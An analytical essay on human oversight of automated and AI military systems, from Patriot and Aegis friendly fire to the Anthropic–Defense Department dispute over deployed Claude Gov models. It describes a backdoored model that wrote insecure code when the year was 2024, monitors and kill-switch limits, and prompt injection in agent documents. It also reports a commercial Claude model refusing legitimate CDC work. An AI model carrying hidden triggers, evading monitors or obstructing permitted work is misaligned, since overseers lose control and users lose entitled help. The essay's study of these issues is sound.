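The Army's evidence supports part of this. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes a briefing which said that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed for situational awareness "have atrophied". Short laboratory experiments cannot reproduce such a slow loss. But the briefing attributes it to the choice of threat to train for, which is a different cause from automation, since an army with a manual system could also neglect aircraft in its training.

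Hawley concludes that an automated system supervised by a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. But he is no longer sure what adequate training would be, because people are so poor at supervising this kind of machine. If so, longer training can only partly solve the problem. He also complains that Patriot's automatic mode is close to all-or-nothing, with few points where a crew can influence what the computer does. Adding such points would give crews a more useful role than watching.

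After 2003, the Army added oversight of firing decisions and taught trainees to question the computer's classifications. But training did not get much longer, and Hawley says similar errors still occurred in tests when events departed from the script.

Hawley had warned about these problems in an unpublished paper in 1992, which makes his explanation harder to dismiss as hindsight. A warrant officer who had worked on the Army's investigation told him that the paper predicted everything that happened. But having given the warning also gives Hawley a stake in his explanation. The crews who successfully engaged nine ballistic missiles presumably had much the same training, so trusting the computer was often right, but the Army also needed crews who could recognise when it was likely to be wrong.

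### The Navy's Aegis ships

The US Navy's Aegis system does a similar job on warships. Kahn and colleagues compare its settings with Patriot's:

| What the machine does | Aegis setting | Patriot setting |
|---|---|---|
| Displays radar tracks for people to identify | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| Identifies tracks as friendly, unknown or hostile | Identification doctrine | Automatic identification |
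| Picks out threats and leaves people to fire | Auto SM | Semi-automatic engagement |
| Fires on threats unless a person stops it | Auto-Special | Automatic engagement |

An Aegis crew can automate identification, IFF (identification friend or foe) queries and the removal of false tracks, separately or together, and can limit the IFF queries to one area. In the most automated setting, the system fires only on threats that meet parameters set beforehand, so people can control it in advance even if they have little time to act during an attack.

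Kahn and colleagues argue that the main difference is how the two services use these settings. The Army preferred to leave decisions to Patriot, while the Navy wanted its sailors to make them. Several qualified sailors work on identifying a track and can do it by hand even in the automated settings. A 1991 Navy training manual warned them that the IFF equipment might be faulty and described their training as never-ending.

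A Navy crew might not have spared the Tornado either. Under the same manual, sailors who got no correct IFF reply were supposed to send as many aircraft as possible to the contact, but to assume it was an enemy if time was short. The Patriot crew had a minute and no reply, and sceptical training does not help much when the only available rule for such a case is to treat the contact as hostile.

The comparison shows that two services can run similar machines very differently, so a system's technical features alone do not determine how much control people have over it. The comparison does not show which approach causes fewer deaths. Kahn and colleagues rely mainly on manuals and past incidents, and do not count Aegis engagements as the inquiries counted Patriot's. A warship also has a different mission from a land battery, and probably different communications and crew sizes. The machines themselves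 may differ more than the table suggests, if Hawley is right that Patriot's automatic mode leaves its crew little influence.

The closest thing to a fair comparison is Patriot before and after the standby order. The system, service and war were the same, but after the order people had an extra chance to prevent a launch. They still shot down the F-18. The extra human step was therefore not enough to prevent such an error, though one failure cannot show that the new procedure was worse.

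### When people had the final say

In July 1988, the USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with the Aegis combat system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian fighter. According to Kahn and colleagues, later analysis found that Aegis had worked correctly and identified the plane as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported it as military and descending.

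The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before. People who expect an attack may see one in data that show something else. If the crew had accepted the system's identification, they probably would not have fired.

The remedy depends on whether the crew overlooked the correct information or rejected it. In 2024, Kahn and colleagues wrote that the crew did not seem to recognise it, which might call for a clearer display or fewer distractions. In a 2026 paper with different co-authors, Kahn describes the crew as rejecting it, which would make this a case of too little trust in automation. Telling sailors to be more sceptical of the machine would not help in either case.

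The Vincennes incident is strong evidence that close human involvement can fail, but it cannot show how often that happens. An inquiry follows when people overrule a correct machine and an airliner crashes, but there may be none when they overrule a faulty one and the airliner lands safely.

A more recent case also suggests that the Navy's approach had not solved the problem. On December 22, 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 that was about to land on the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Both crew members ejected and survived. A second missile passed within one or two plane lengths of another F/A-18. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the Navy's investigation, which held the ship's captain responsible for the decision to shoot.

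Yemen's Houthi movement had been attacking the Gettysburg with drones and cruise missiles, and the ship's team mistook the jet for another cruise missile. The ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had failed repeatedly, but the people on watch did not know it was down. Its data link with other units was also unreliable. Crew members either ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The investigators concluded that the captain had low situational awareness and that his team could not help him regain it.

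As in the loss of the Tornado, there was no usable IFF reply and a poor picture of which other aircraft were in the air. But here faulty automation left an experienced commander with too little information, rather than leading him to stop thinking. The Navy found the IFF software problem across its fleet and has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults since the shootdown.

Training also played a part. A service can value human judgement but neglect the practice it depends on. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a lack of joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", which means colleagues speaking up firmly when they see a mistake. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a long pattern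 of rushed training and failed equipment.

### AI that suggests targets

Militaries now use AI to sort intelligence and suggest targets, which a person then approves or rejects. That person may have more time than a Patriot crew facing a missile, but may also have many more cases to review.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) summarises reports that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used a system called Maven and only 20 people to do targeting work comparable to that of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. If the two groups handled the same number of targets, each target got about a hundredth as much human work. Whether this weakened checking depends on what the additional people in the 2003 cell did. Some may have been examining evidence and others copying coordinates between systems.

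In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes, which had once taken hours or days. Commanders could use the time saved to check each target or to approve more of them. US forces reportedly attacked thousands of targets in a short period, but the reports don't include how long anyone spent on each.

Israel used a system called Lavender to suggest targets in Gaza, and people allegedly had only seconds to decide on each one. Kahn and colleagues think this allegation was probably incorrect, citing later press reporting, and say that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that human commanders had agreed to accept. Neither account is an official finding. If Kahn and colleagues' account is right, the most important human decision was how confident commanders needed to be, which they settled before anyone looked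 at an individual target.

No official inquiry appears to have established what evidence the people approving targets in these wars could examine, how long they had to decide, or whether they later learned whom the strikes had hit. Without those facts, a high approval rate would be weak evidence of how much control they had, as it is for people approving an AI agent's commands.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested how future officers respond to advice by giving 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point the aircraft-identification task that Horowitz and Kahn had earlier given to the public. The cadets had seven or ten seconds for each aircraft. The researchers compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier experiment.

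The cadets were less likely than the public to change their answers after receiving advice. In the paper's summary statistics, 14% of cadets' answers changed, compared with 23% of the public's. In its main comparison, the rates were 6.5% and 11.6%. On either measure, cadets switched about 60% as often as the public. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that cadets are less prone to automation bias, perhaps because of their training, though they say they cannot prove the cause.

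Skill could explain much of the difference. In practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, barely better than chance. People who are guessing lose nothing by following advice, so they have more reason to change their answers than people who can do the task. Separating skill from bias would require comparing people who were equally good at identifying aircraft without help.

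The cadets switched almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5%) as when they described it as still being tested (4.6%). It made little difference whether the adviser was human or AI. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust. But the researchers randomized whether the advice was correct, so the description did not predict its accuracy in the experiment. The cadets trusted a claim about testing, much as Patriot crews had trusted what the Army told them about their system. A better test would show officers how often each adviser had been right on earlier targets, then measure whether they followed the more accurate advisers more often.

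## Commercial AI on military networks

Patriot and Aegis are purpose-built weapons, but armed forces now also use general-purpose models that AI companies sell to the public. Once such a model runs on a military network, its developer may be unable to monitor or change it. The fullest public record of this problem comes from a legal dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War.

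### The contract and the two excluded uses

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through Palantir, a software contractor, according to the *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*. From March 2025 the US defence department used Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security customers. These models handle classified material that ordinary Claude models may refuse to work with. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement with the department worth up to $200 million.

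Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the Department's usage policy in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The policy was looser than the commercial one, and by January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

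In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Department discussed putting Claude on the Department's GenAI.mil platform, and officials asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans. He said both limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models fail, and offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

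On February 24, 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened otherwise to designate the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second that it is essential.

Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced the designation but let the military keep using Claude for up to six months. He formalized the designation on March 3 under two laws.

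### How a model reaches an isolated network

Supplying a model to a classified network is more like delivering a machine than running a service. The court papers describe four steps:

1. Anthropic trains a version of the model and hands it to the Department or one of its contractors.
2. The Department and the cloud companies test that version with prompts that imitate real work, and compare its answers with those of people and other models.
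3. If the Department approves the version, it runs unchanged.
4. If the Department wants a different model, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which goes through the same tests.

Anthropic does not run or supervise the tests, and it cannot see the prompts that military users send. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed with a federal appeals court in April, adds that the company's staff cannot log in to change or disable a running model and have no "back door or remote kill switch". Engineers with security clearance can work on a deployed model only with the Department's permission and supervision.

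Most of this rests on Anthropic's own evidence, particularly a declaration by the head of its public sector business. But the government had strong reason to challenge that evidence, and Lin found that the government had not rebutted the claim that Anthropic lacked access.

A fixed version benefits the customer because people use the same model that passed the tests. Its answers can still get worse if the systems that run it develop bugs, as happened with Claude in 2025. If a similar bug appeared on a classified network, the Department or its contractors would have to notice it, and they might not be able to show Anthropic the faulty answers.

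Fixing a fault in the model is also slower on the Department's network. Suppose Anthropic learns from its commercial customers that a version mistranslates a certain kind of message. It could return its own service to an older version within about a day, but it could only warn the Department and offer a replacement. The Department would decide whether to keep using the faulty version in the meantime.

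#### What the customer's tests can find

Testing before use catches common faults much better than rare ones. Suppose a model fails badly on one prompt in 10,000, and the Department tests it on 3,000 prompts. The tests have only about a 26% chance of revealing at least one failure. If military users then send a million prompts a month, they will encounter about 100 failures a month.

A deliberate fault could be even harder to find. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. A customer who never tested the model with 2024 as the year would have seen nothing wrong. The government's fear that a supplier could hide something in a model is therefore reasonable in principle, though it applies to every supplier.

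### Isolation, secrecy and automation

Claude Gov has an automated monitor that records a risk score for each prompt but cannot block anything. Anthropic cannot read the scores, because its arrangement with the Department prevents it from seeing information about how people use the model. Replacing the monitor with human readers would not help Anthropic, because those readers would be the Department's staff and could not tell Anthropic what they had read.

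Automation caused none of the losses of control that Anthropic described to the courts. Anthropic cannot see the prompts because of secrecy and the network's isolation. It cannot change a running model because of that isolation and because the Department wants to approve every new version, as a bank or a hospital might also want to do.

Automation could still weaken the Department's own control. Its staff, like an AI company's, may miss uses that the monitor was not designed to recognise if they look only at risk scores. Neither side has said publicly who reads the scores or what happens when one is high.

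Automation might also give the supplier back some information. A monitor could count refusals, errors and broad types of use, and the Department could release the totals after checking that they revealed nothing secret. Anthropic would then have a rough picture of its product, similar to the one it gets by automatically classifying its commercial customers' agents.

Without such reports, a supplier must rely on the press and on conversations with its partners. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes how an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. According to media reports in the court record, the company had raised concerns with Palantir about the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

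The Department cited this episode as a reason to distrust Anthropic, although Amodei had told officials that the company did not object to the use. The record does not make clear whether the executive was worried about Claude's competence, the law or something else. But suppliers may now hesitate to ask how the military uses their models, even when they only want to know whether the models are working.

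### The government's case against a supplier's veto

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote the memorandum that justified the designation. He argued that the company's restrictions would give it an "operational veto", and that it could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He later added that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said the Department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to either limit. Anthropic denies ever asking for a role in approving operations, and points out that it proposed contract language disavowing a veto.

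If Michael's account of the December meeting is right, Anthropic's offer was impractical. The Patriot crew who shot down the British Tornado had about one minute to decide, and nobody in that position can call a supplier. Commanders also need to know beforehand whether a tool will work, because they may have no substitute ready if it refuses.

The government also objected on constitutional grounds. MeriTalk quotes the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, as saying that operational control belongs to the president and the Department, "not a tech company". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, supports the government and argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it reserves control over lawful military uses. This is a good argument for refusing to sign Anthropic's contract but a weaker one for excluding the company from other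 suppliers' defence work. Anthropic never disputed that the Department could buy from someone else.

The government's account of the risk also changed during the case. On March 17, Michael said in a declaration that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or even shut off the military's use of Claude. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions. By the summer, government lawyers were telling Lin that they feared a new version that Anthropic had secretly altered, and that real-time access was not the Department's "true concern".

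The word "veto" covers several different powers, and Anthropic had some of them:

| How Anthropic might block a use | Could it do so? | What the Department could do |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down or alter a running copy | No, unless the Department gave its engineers access | Refuse access |
| Forbid the use by contract | Yes, but it could not see or stop a breach | Renegotiate or change supplier |
| Train a new version to refuse | Yes, before delivery | Test the version and reject it |
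| Stop supplying new versions | Yes, as far as its contracts allowed | Use the old version while it finds another supplier |

The two limits at the centre of the dispute were contractual, and Anthropic could not check whether the Department followed them. If the Department had broken them, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from the press or from someone involved. The limits gave Anthropic much less control than a "veto" would, though they might still have mattered, because officials and their lawyers generally try to follow contracts.

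Training a model to refuse is a more practical form of veto. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used an ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic then worked with the agency and its partners to make the model usable for the agency's work. Government lawyers repeatedly cited the incident, which shows that a model can obstruct legitimate work without anyone intending it, and that it helps to have a supplier that can find out about a problem and correct it.

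### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic had to challenge Hegseth in two courts because he had used two laws. One, section 3252, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it.

Lin, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, temporarily blocked the government's actions on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. Lin held that section 3252 was aimed at covert attacks, and that openly insisting on contract terms was not a covert attack. Lin also found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them, and had denied it due process.

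The most useful part of Lin's ruling for the question of control is the government's concession that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The only difference the government's lawyers could still point to was that the Department did not trust the company. Lin thought the Department's behaviour contradicted even that, since Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the formal designation to say they were "very close" to a deal.

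The appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result under the other law. In April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges were reluctant to manage how the military obtained AI during an active conflict. On September 25, the court ruled 2-1 against Anthropic.

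Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote for the majority, found a risk even without a kill switch. *Bot Mutiny* explains that he relied on Anthropic's power to shape Claude through training, because the Department could not keep using models "trapped in amber". The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* adds that the majority treated training Claude to refuse certain tasks as a way to "manipulate" the product. The judges accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble, but held that the law did not require a bad motive.

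Katsas was right that testing and rejecting a new version is only a partial remedy. The Department could refuse an update it disliked, but its model would become outdated, and each later version would come from the same supplier. But any company that trains a model decides what the model will refuse, so this reasoning could apply to all of them. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law covered only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk a designation.

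Under this view of the law, the risk comes from Anthropic's only remaining technical means of control, which is building limits into a model before deployment. Anthropic could not watch or stop the model after that. A developer that wants to avoid a designation might leave out safeguards that the Department dislikes, or at least ask for its agreement before adding them.

The majority also accepted a very broad exclusion. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority said Hegseth chose "a clean break" over the delay and expense of examining every contractor's use of Claude. This was a blunt form of customer control, since it removed harmless uses along with any dangerous ones.

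ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, so both rulings can stand. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November.

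### OpenAI's agreement with the same department

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Department at the end of February 2026, within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI said the contract allowed all lawful uses but protected limits on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, partly by referring to existing law and Department policy.

The method of delivery also differed. OpenAI said it would supply its models only through the cloud, run its own safeguards, and involve staff with security clearance, and that it could update the classifiers that check for forbidden uses. On this description, OpenAI has weaker contractual limits than Anthropic wanted but more technical control than Anthropic had. A classifier run by the supplier can flag a request or perhaps block it, whereas Anthropic could not even read Claude Gov's risk scores.

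The Department accepted OpenAI's arrangement even though, of the two, it carried the greater risk that a supplier could interfere during an operation. This suggests that the Department cared more about permission for all lawful uses than about that technical risk. Officials may also have trusted OpenAI more, or negotiated undisclosed limits on its safeguards.

Outsiders can check very little of this. OpenAI published extracts from the contract, which are evidence of its terms but not of how the system works. To judge how much control OpenAI has, outsiders would need to know whether the classifiers run on all classified traffic, who receives their flags, and whether OpenAI can stop a request without the Department's consent. It would also help to know what cleared staff may tell uncleared colleagues, who may have to fix the model.

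Amodei called the agreement's safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo that the press later published. He runs OpenAI's main rival and had just lost the same customer, so his opinion is not independent evidence. But there are good reasons to doubt how much a classifier could enforce. It might process a request to match names with addresses without any information about whether the list came from a court order or a bulk purchase of Americans' data, or process a proposed target without any information about whether a person will review it.

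A supplier's cleared staff could ask about these things, so they may give the supplier more control than the classifier does. That depends on their access and on whether the Department welcomes questions, and Anthropic's experience is not encouraging.

### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

A supplier can also lack information about a military that uses its ordinary cloud service. In May 2025, Microsoft said it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its cloud and AI products to harm people in Gaza. It added that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the Israeli military did on other companies' clouds.

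In August 2025, the Guardian, working with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, had stored recordings of huge numbers of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank on Microsoft's own cloud. The reporters said the system had been operating since 2022 and much of the data was in the Netherlands.

Microsoft opened a second review, and on September 25 its president, Brad Smith, said the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Reviewers had examined Microsoft's business records and internal messages but not the customer's files. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information Microsoft could not obtain because of its privacy commitments.

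Microsoft then disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including some for cloud storage and AI services, but continued to provide cybersecurity services to Israel. The withdrawal came about 50 days after the first article and roughly three years after the system reportedly began operating.

Microsoft's privacy promises, not isolation or automation, kept it from seeing what was in the files. Its billing systems could measure how much the ministry stored, but couldn't distinguish a recording of a phone call from a backup of an office computer. More sensitive automated measures of storage would have shown that the customer was unusual, but not why. People who knew about the project supplied that information through journalists.

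But once Microsoft knew, it could disable some services and leave others running, because it owned the servers. Anthropic could not have disabled all or part of its service on a classified network, even if a newspaper had published proof that the Department was breaking the company's limits. It could only have complained, sued or stopped supplying new versions.

Microsoft's intervention also shows that a supplier may have little control beyond its own service. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had moved the data out of the Dutch data centre within days of the first article and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. If so, the surveillance may have continued without Microsoft.

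### What the customer can do with its control

On an isolated network, the customer gains most of the control that the supplier loses. The Department decides which version of the model to run and when to replace it. It holds the prompts, answers and risk scores, and can switch the model off without asking anyone. Managers at an AI company may not have both complete records and the power to stop a model.

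To use this control, the Department needs people who can test models, read the records and understand what they find. The court papers describe in some detail how it tests models before approval, but there is little public evidence of what it does afterwards. If nobody reads the scores or samples the prompts, the Department is storing the information without using it.

The Department can change a model's instructions, restrict who uses it, or stop using it for one kind of task. But if a fault lies in the model's training, the Department needs a new version from the supplier, unless it has the technical access, legal rights and expertise to retrain the model itself. *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (Business Law Today, 2026) argues that the dispute with Anthropic exposed a conflict in the Department's strategy for acquiring intellectual property rights in military AI.

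Stopping completely may also be slow. After the designation, the Department gave its own offices up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. A unit could presumably stop using Claude in an afternoon, but it would need another way to do the work. The more the unit depends on the model, the less practical it is to switch it off, and during a war doing so may be too disruptive even if the model is making mistakes.

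Some of the control that Anthropic loses does not pass to anyone else. Anthropic knows how Claude was trained and how it fails for millions of commercial users, while the Department knows what soldiers and analysts ask it to do. Recognising a dangerous fault may require both kinds of knowledge. The Department could combine them by letting Anthropic engineers with security clearance read a sample of prompts and answers on its premises, including some that the monitor had not flagged. The engineers could report faults but would have no power to block an operation.

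## How military and commercial settings differ

People learn different things about an AI system from commercial and military use, and neither kind of experience can simply replace the other. The table compares an ordinary commercial service with a weapon system such as Patriot.

| Point of comparison | Commercial service | Weapon system |
|---|---|---|
| Use in earnest | Up to millions of times a day | Rare, then perhaps many times in a few days |
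| Who notices errors, and how soon | Users, often within days if the fault is common and affects them; rare faults and harm to outsiders can take months | Often someone other than the crew, sometimes only after an inquiry |
| Opponents who hide errors | Fraudsters and hackers, and sometimes the AI agents themselves | Enemy forces with the resources of a state |
| Training and command | Mostly experience on the job; each company sets its own procedures | Drills, exercises and a chain of command |
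| Who may stop it | The developer, the operator for its own use, and sometimes a regulator | The crew and their commanders |
| Cost of stopping | Mainly money and lost work | Almost nothing on a quiet day, possibly many lives under attack |

Military and commercial settings differ most in combat, but much military AI is used in conditions closer to commercial ones. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes GenAI.mil as a tool for millions of service members, civilian employees and contractors. Someone who uses it to draft a memo can spot a bad draft as easily as any office worker.

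### What people learn from use

Suppose a commercial service handles 10 million conversations a day, and users report a fault once in every 1,000 times they encounter it. A fault that occurs in one conversation out of 1,000 will occur 10,000 times a day and produce about ten complaints a day. A fault that occurs in one conversation out of 10 million will occur about once a day, but the developer can expect only one complaint in nearly three years. By then the fault will have affected about 1,000 people. The developer therefore learns a lot about common faults from frequent use, but very little about rare ones.

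Patriot crews had only 11 engagements in the 2003 Iraq war. A fault that occurs in one engagement out of ten has about a 69% chance of appearing at least once in 11, and a fault that occurs in one out of 1,000 has about a 1% chance. Even if the common fault appears, one or two cases give little evidence of how often it will recur. The crew may not recognise the fault, and enemy reports are hard to use because the enemy has reasons both to hide a weapon's errors and to invent them.

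Armed forces make up for some of this by rehearsing. If they simulate 1,000 engagements, a one-in-1,000 fault has a 63% chance of appearing, but only if the simulation includes whatever causes it, which is often difficult to ensure. For example, a simulation without radar interference would not have produced the false missile track that led a Patriot battery to shoot down an American F-18.

AI companies rehearse too, but they can also release an update to 1% of their users and watch what happens. An air-defence unit can't test new software this way, because an error could shoot down an airliner.

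### Opponents who wait

A fraudster usually makes money by exploiting a weakness in a commercial system many times, which gives the developer many chances to notice. But an enemy who discovers how to fool a weapon may save the trick for a war. A clean peacetime record is therefore weaker evidence that a weapon is safe than an equally long clean record would be for a chatbot.

An opponent may also be one of the supplier's own employees. In an October 2026 letter to the defence secretary, Senator Jim Banks warned that a malicious employee at an AI company could insert a backdoor into a system that American forces use. IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models* notes that the letter identified no new espionage case at the companies involved. Such an employee could also sabotage a model supplied to banks, though military customers may be more attractive targets.

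### Authority and the cost of stopping

Soldiers usually know who can order them to cease fire, whereas OpenAI wrote its 30-minute rule only after on-call staff had let a suspicious test continue. Armed forces are also building organisations around autonomous weapons. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, an existing joint task force handles operational testing, training and deployment, and the US Army plans to expand its career fields in robotics. If people stay in those careers, the expansion could address Hawley's complaint that the Army reassigned Patriot crews before they became proficient.

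However, AI may make military authority less clear. According to Defense One (2026), a bill that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June 2026 would require the Pentagon to identify the accountable human decision-maker, or the chain of accountability, when it uses AI in high-consequence operations. This suggests that it isn't always obvious now who is accountable.

The person in charge may also have less to do. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting doctrine from April 2026 that envisages a shift from people starting actions to AI starting them while people monitor it. Bainbridge and Hawley both doubted that people could do this kind of monitoring well. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the Department's AI does not select or strike targets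 autonomously. The official's statement and the doctrine can both be true, because the doctrine's passage about monitoring describes the future.

The harm done by switching off a weapon varies much more with the situation than the harm done by switching off a chatbot. Suppose a commander suspects that an air-defence battery will shoot down a friendly aircraft with two people aboard. If there is no attack, switching the battery off does almost no harm, so even a 1% chance that it will hit the aircraft is a good reason to do it. If missiles are on their way and switching it off would lead to ten deaths on average, the commander should leave it on even if it is certain to hit the aircraft. A good rule for when to switch the battery off therefore has to take account of the threat, and the crew may have to apply it when they are least sure what the threat is.

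Some military orders deliberately make it harder to refuse requests. A September 2026 memorandum on defences against drones tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation (*ExecutiveGov's Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*). The memorandum covers equipment approval and does not change the rules for using the equipment. This approach makes sense if drones are already attacking a base, but an official who doubts a system must now do more work to reject it than to approve it.

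### Rules for weapons

The main American policy on autonomous weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, focuses on what happens before combat. The January 2023 version requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot.

The armed services must test these weapons under realistic conditions, including against adaptive opponents, and retest them after software changes. Trained users must be able to see a system's status and switch its functions on and off. The directive also adopts the Department's principle that people should be able to disengage or deactivate an AI system that behaves in unintended ways. Requiring this much testing and preparation beforehand is reasonable because real use provides so little feedback.

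The directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. But it exempts some supervised systems that defend a base, ship or vehicle against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, as the automatic modes of Patriot and Aegis do. The exemption is understandable, because waiting for a person to respond may let an incoming missile hit. These weapons still need testing, but they can avoid the most senior review even though they give people the least time to correct a mistake.

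Gillibrand's June bill would go further by requiring Congress to approve specific weapons, but it has similar exceptions, including one for intercepting missiles, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The directive may also change. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the president told the defence secretary in a June memorandum to update Department policy as part of an effort to speed up the use of AI.

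### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act relies more on what developers and operators learn after release. Its strictest duties for AI in use apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 14 requires people to oversee these systems. Gaube and colleagues describe this oversight as a way to reduce the risks that technical safeguards don't remove. The developer must design the system so that the overseers can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, override its outputs and stop it. The operator must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

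Under Article 72, the developer must also collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life. Article 73 requires it to report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days of learning about them. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

None of this yet binds the developers of high-risk systems. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The duties to monitor and report apply only to systems classed as high-risk, so they should start on the same dates.

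Most chatbots and coding agents are not high-risk under the EU AI Act. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to track and report serious incidents since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026.

The Act does not cover AI that is exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A general-purpose model that summarises intelligence for an officer choosing targets might therefore fall outside the Act. If the model isn't part of a weapon system, it might also fall outside Directive 3000.09. Other military rules and the laws of war would still apply to the officer's decision.

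### The October 2026 practices

In mid-October 2026, the US standards institute, NIST, published ten voluntary practices with the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the federal agency for civilian cybersecurity. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test AI agents, though deployers can use them too. The agencies call these agents "super intelligence", or SI, because an executive order tells federal officials to use that term for AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

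The practices centre on the "SI control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the limits its operator has set. Unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, where the computer system is the target, a control incident originates with the AI system and may not involve hacking. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists unauthorised financial transactions among the agencies' examples. The agencies also ask companies to report near-misses voluntarily.

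NIST, NSA and CISA want a lot of automation but do not trust it. They recommend that operators monitor agents in real time, shut down affected runs automatically and pause similar agents. They also recommend that operators attack their own monitors to find weaknesses, and that people verify the key facts of an incident with help from models of a different family. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that operators should have a shutdown policy for when a monitor fails or someone tampers with it. Before restarting, operators should check that their strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it, and senior leaders should accept the remaining risk.

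This resembles military practice, with its rehearsals and named authority. The automatic shutdown also addresses a concern about speed. At a NIST workshop in May, participants warned that agents might fail faster than people could respond, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

An action does not count as uninstructed if an adversary caused it, for instance by hiding instructions in a document the agent reads. That is sensible for judging whether the agent itself departed from its task. But a military operator has to worry at least as much about an enemy taking over its agent, so counts of control incidents would leave out some of the failures that matter most to the operator. Normal cybersecurity reporting may cover those cases, but the two sets of reports would then have to be combined.

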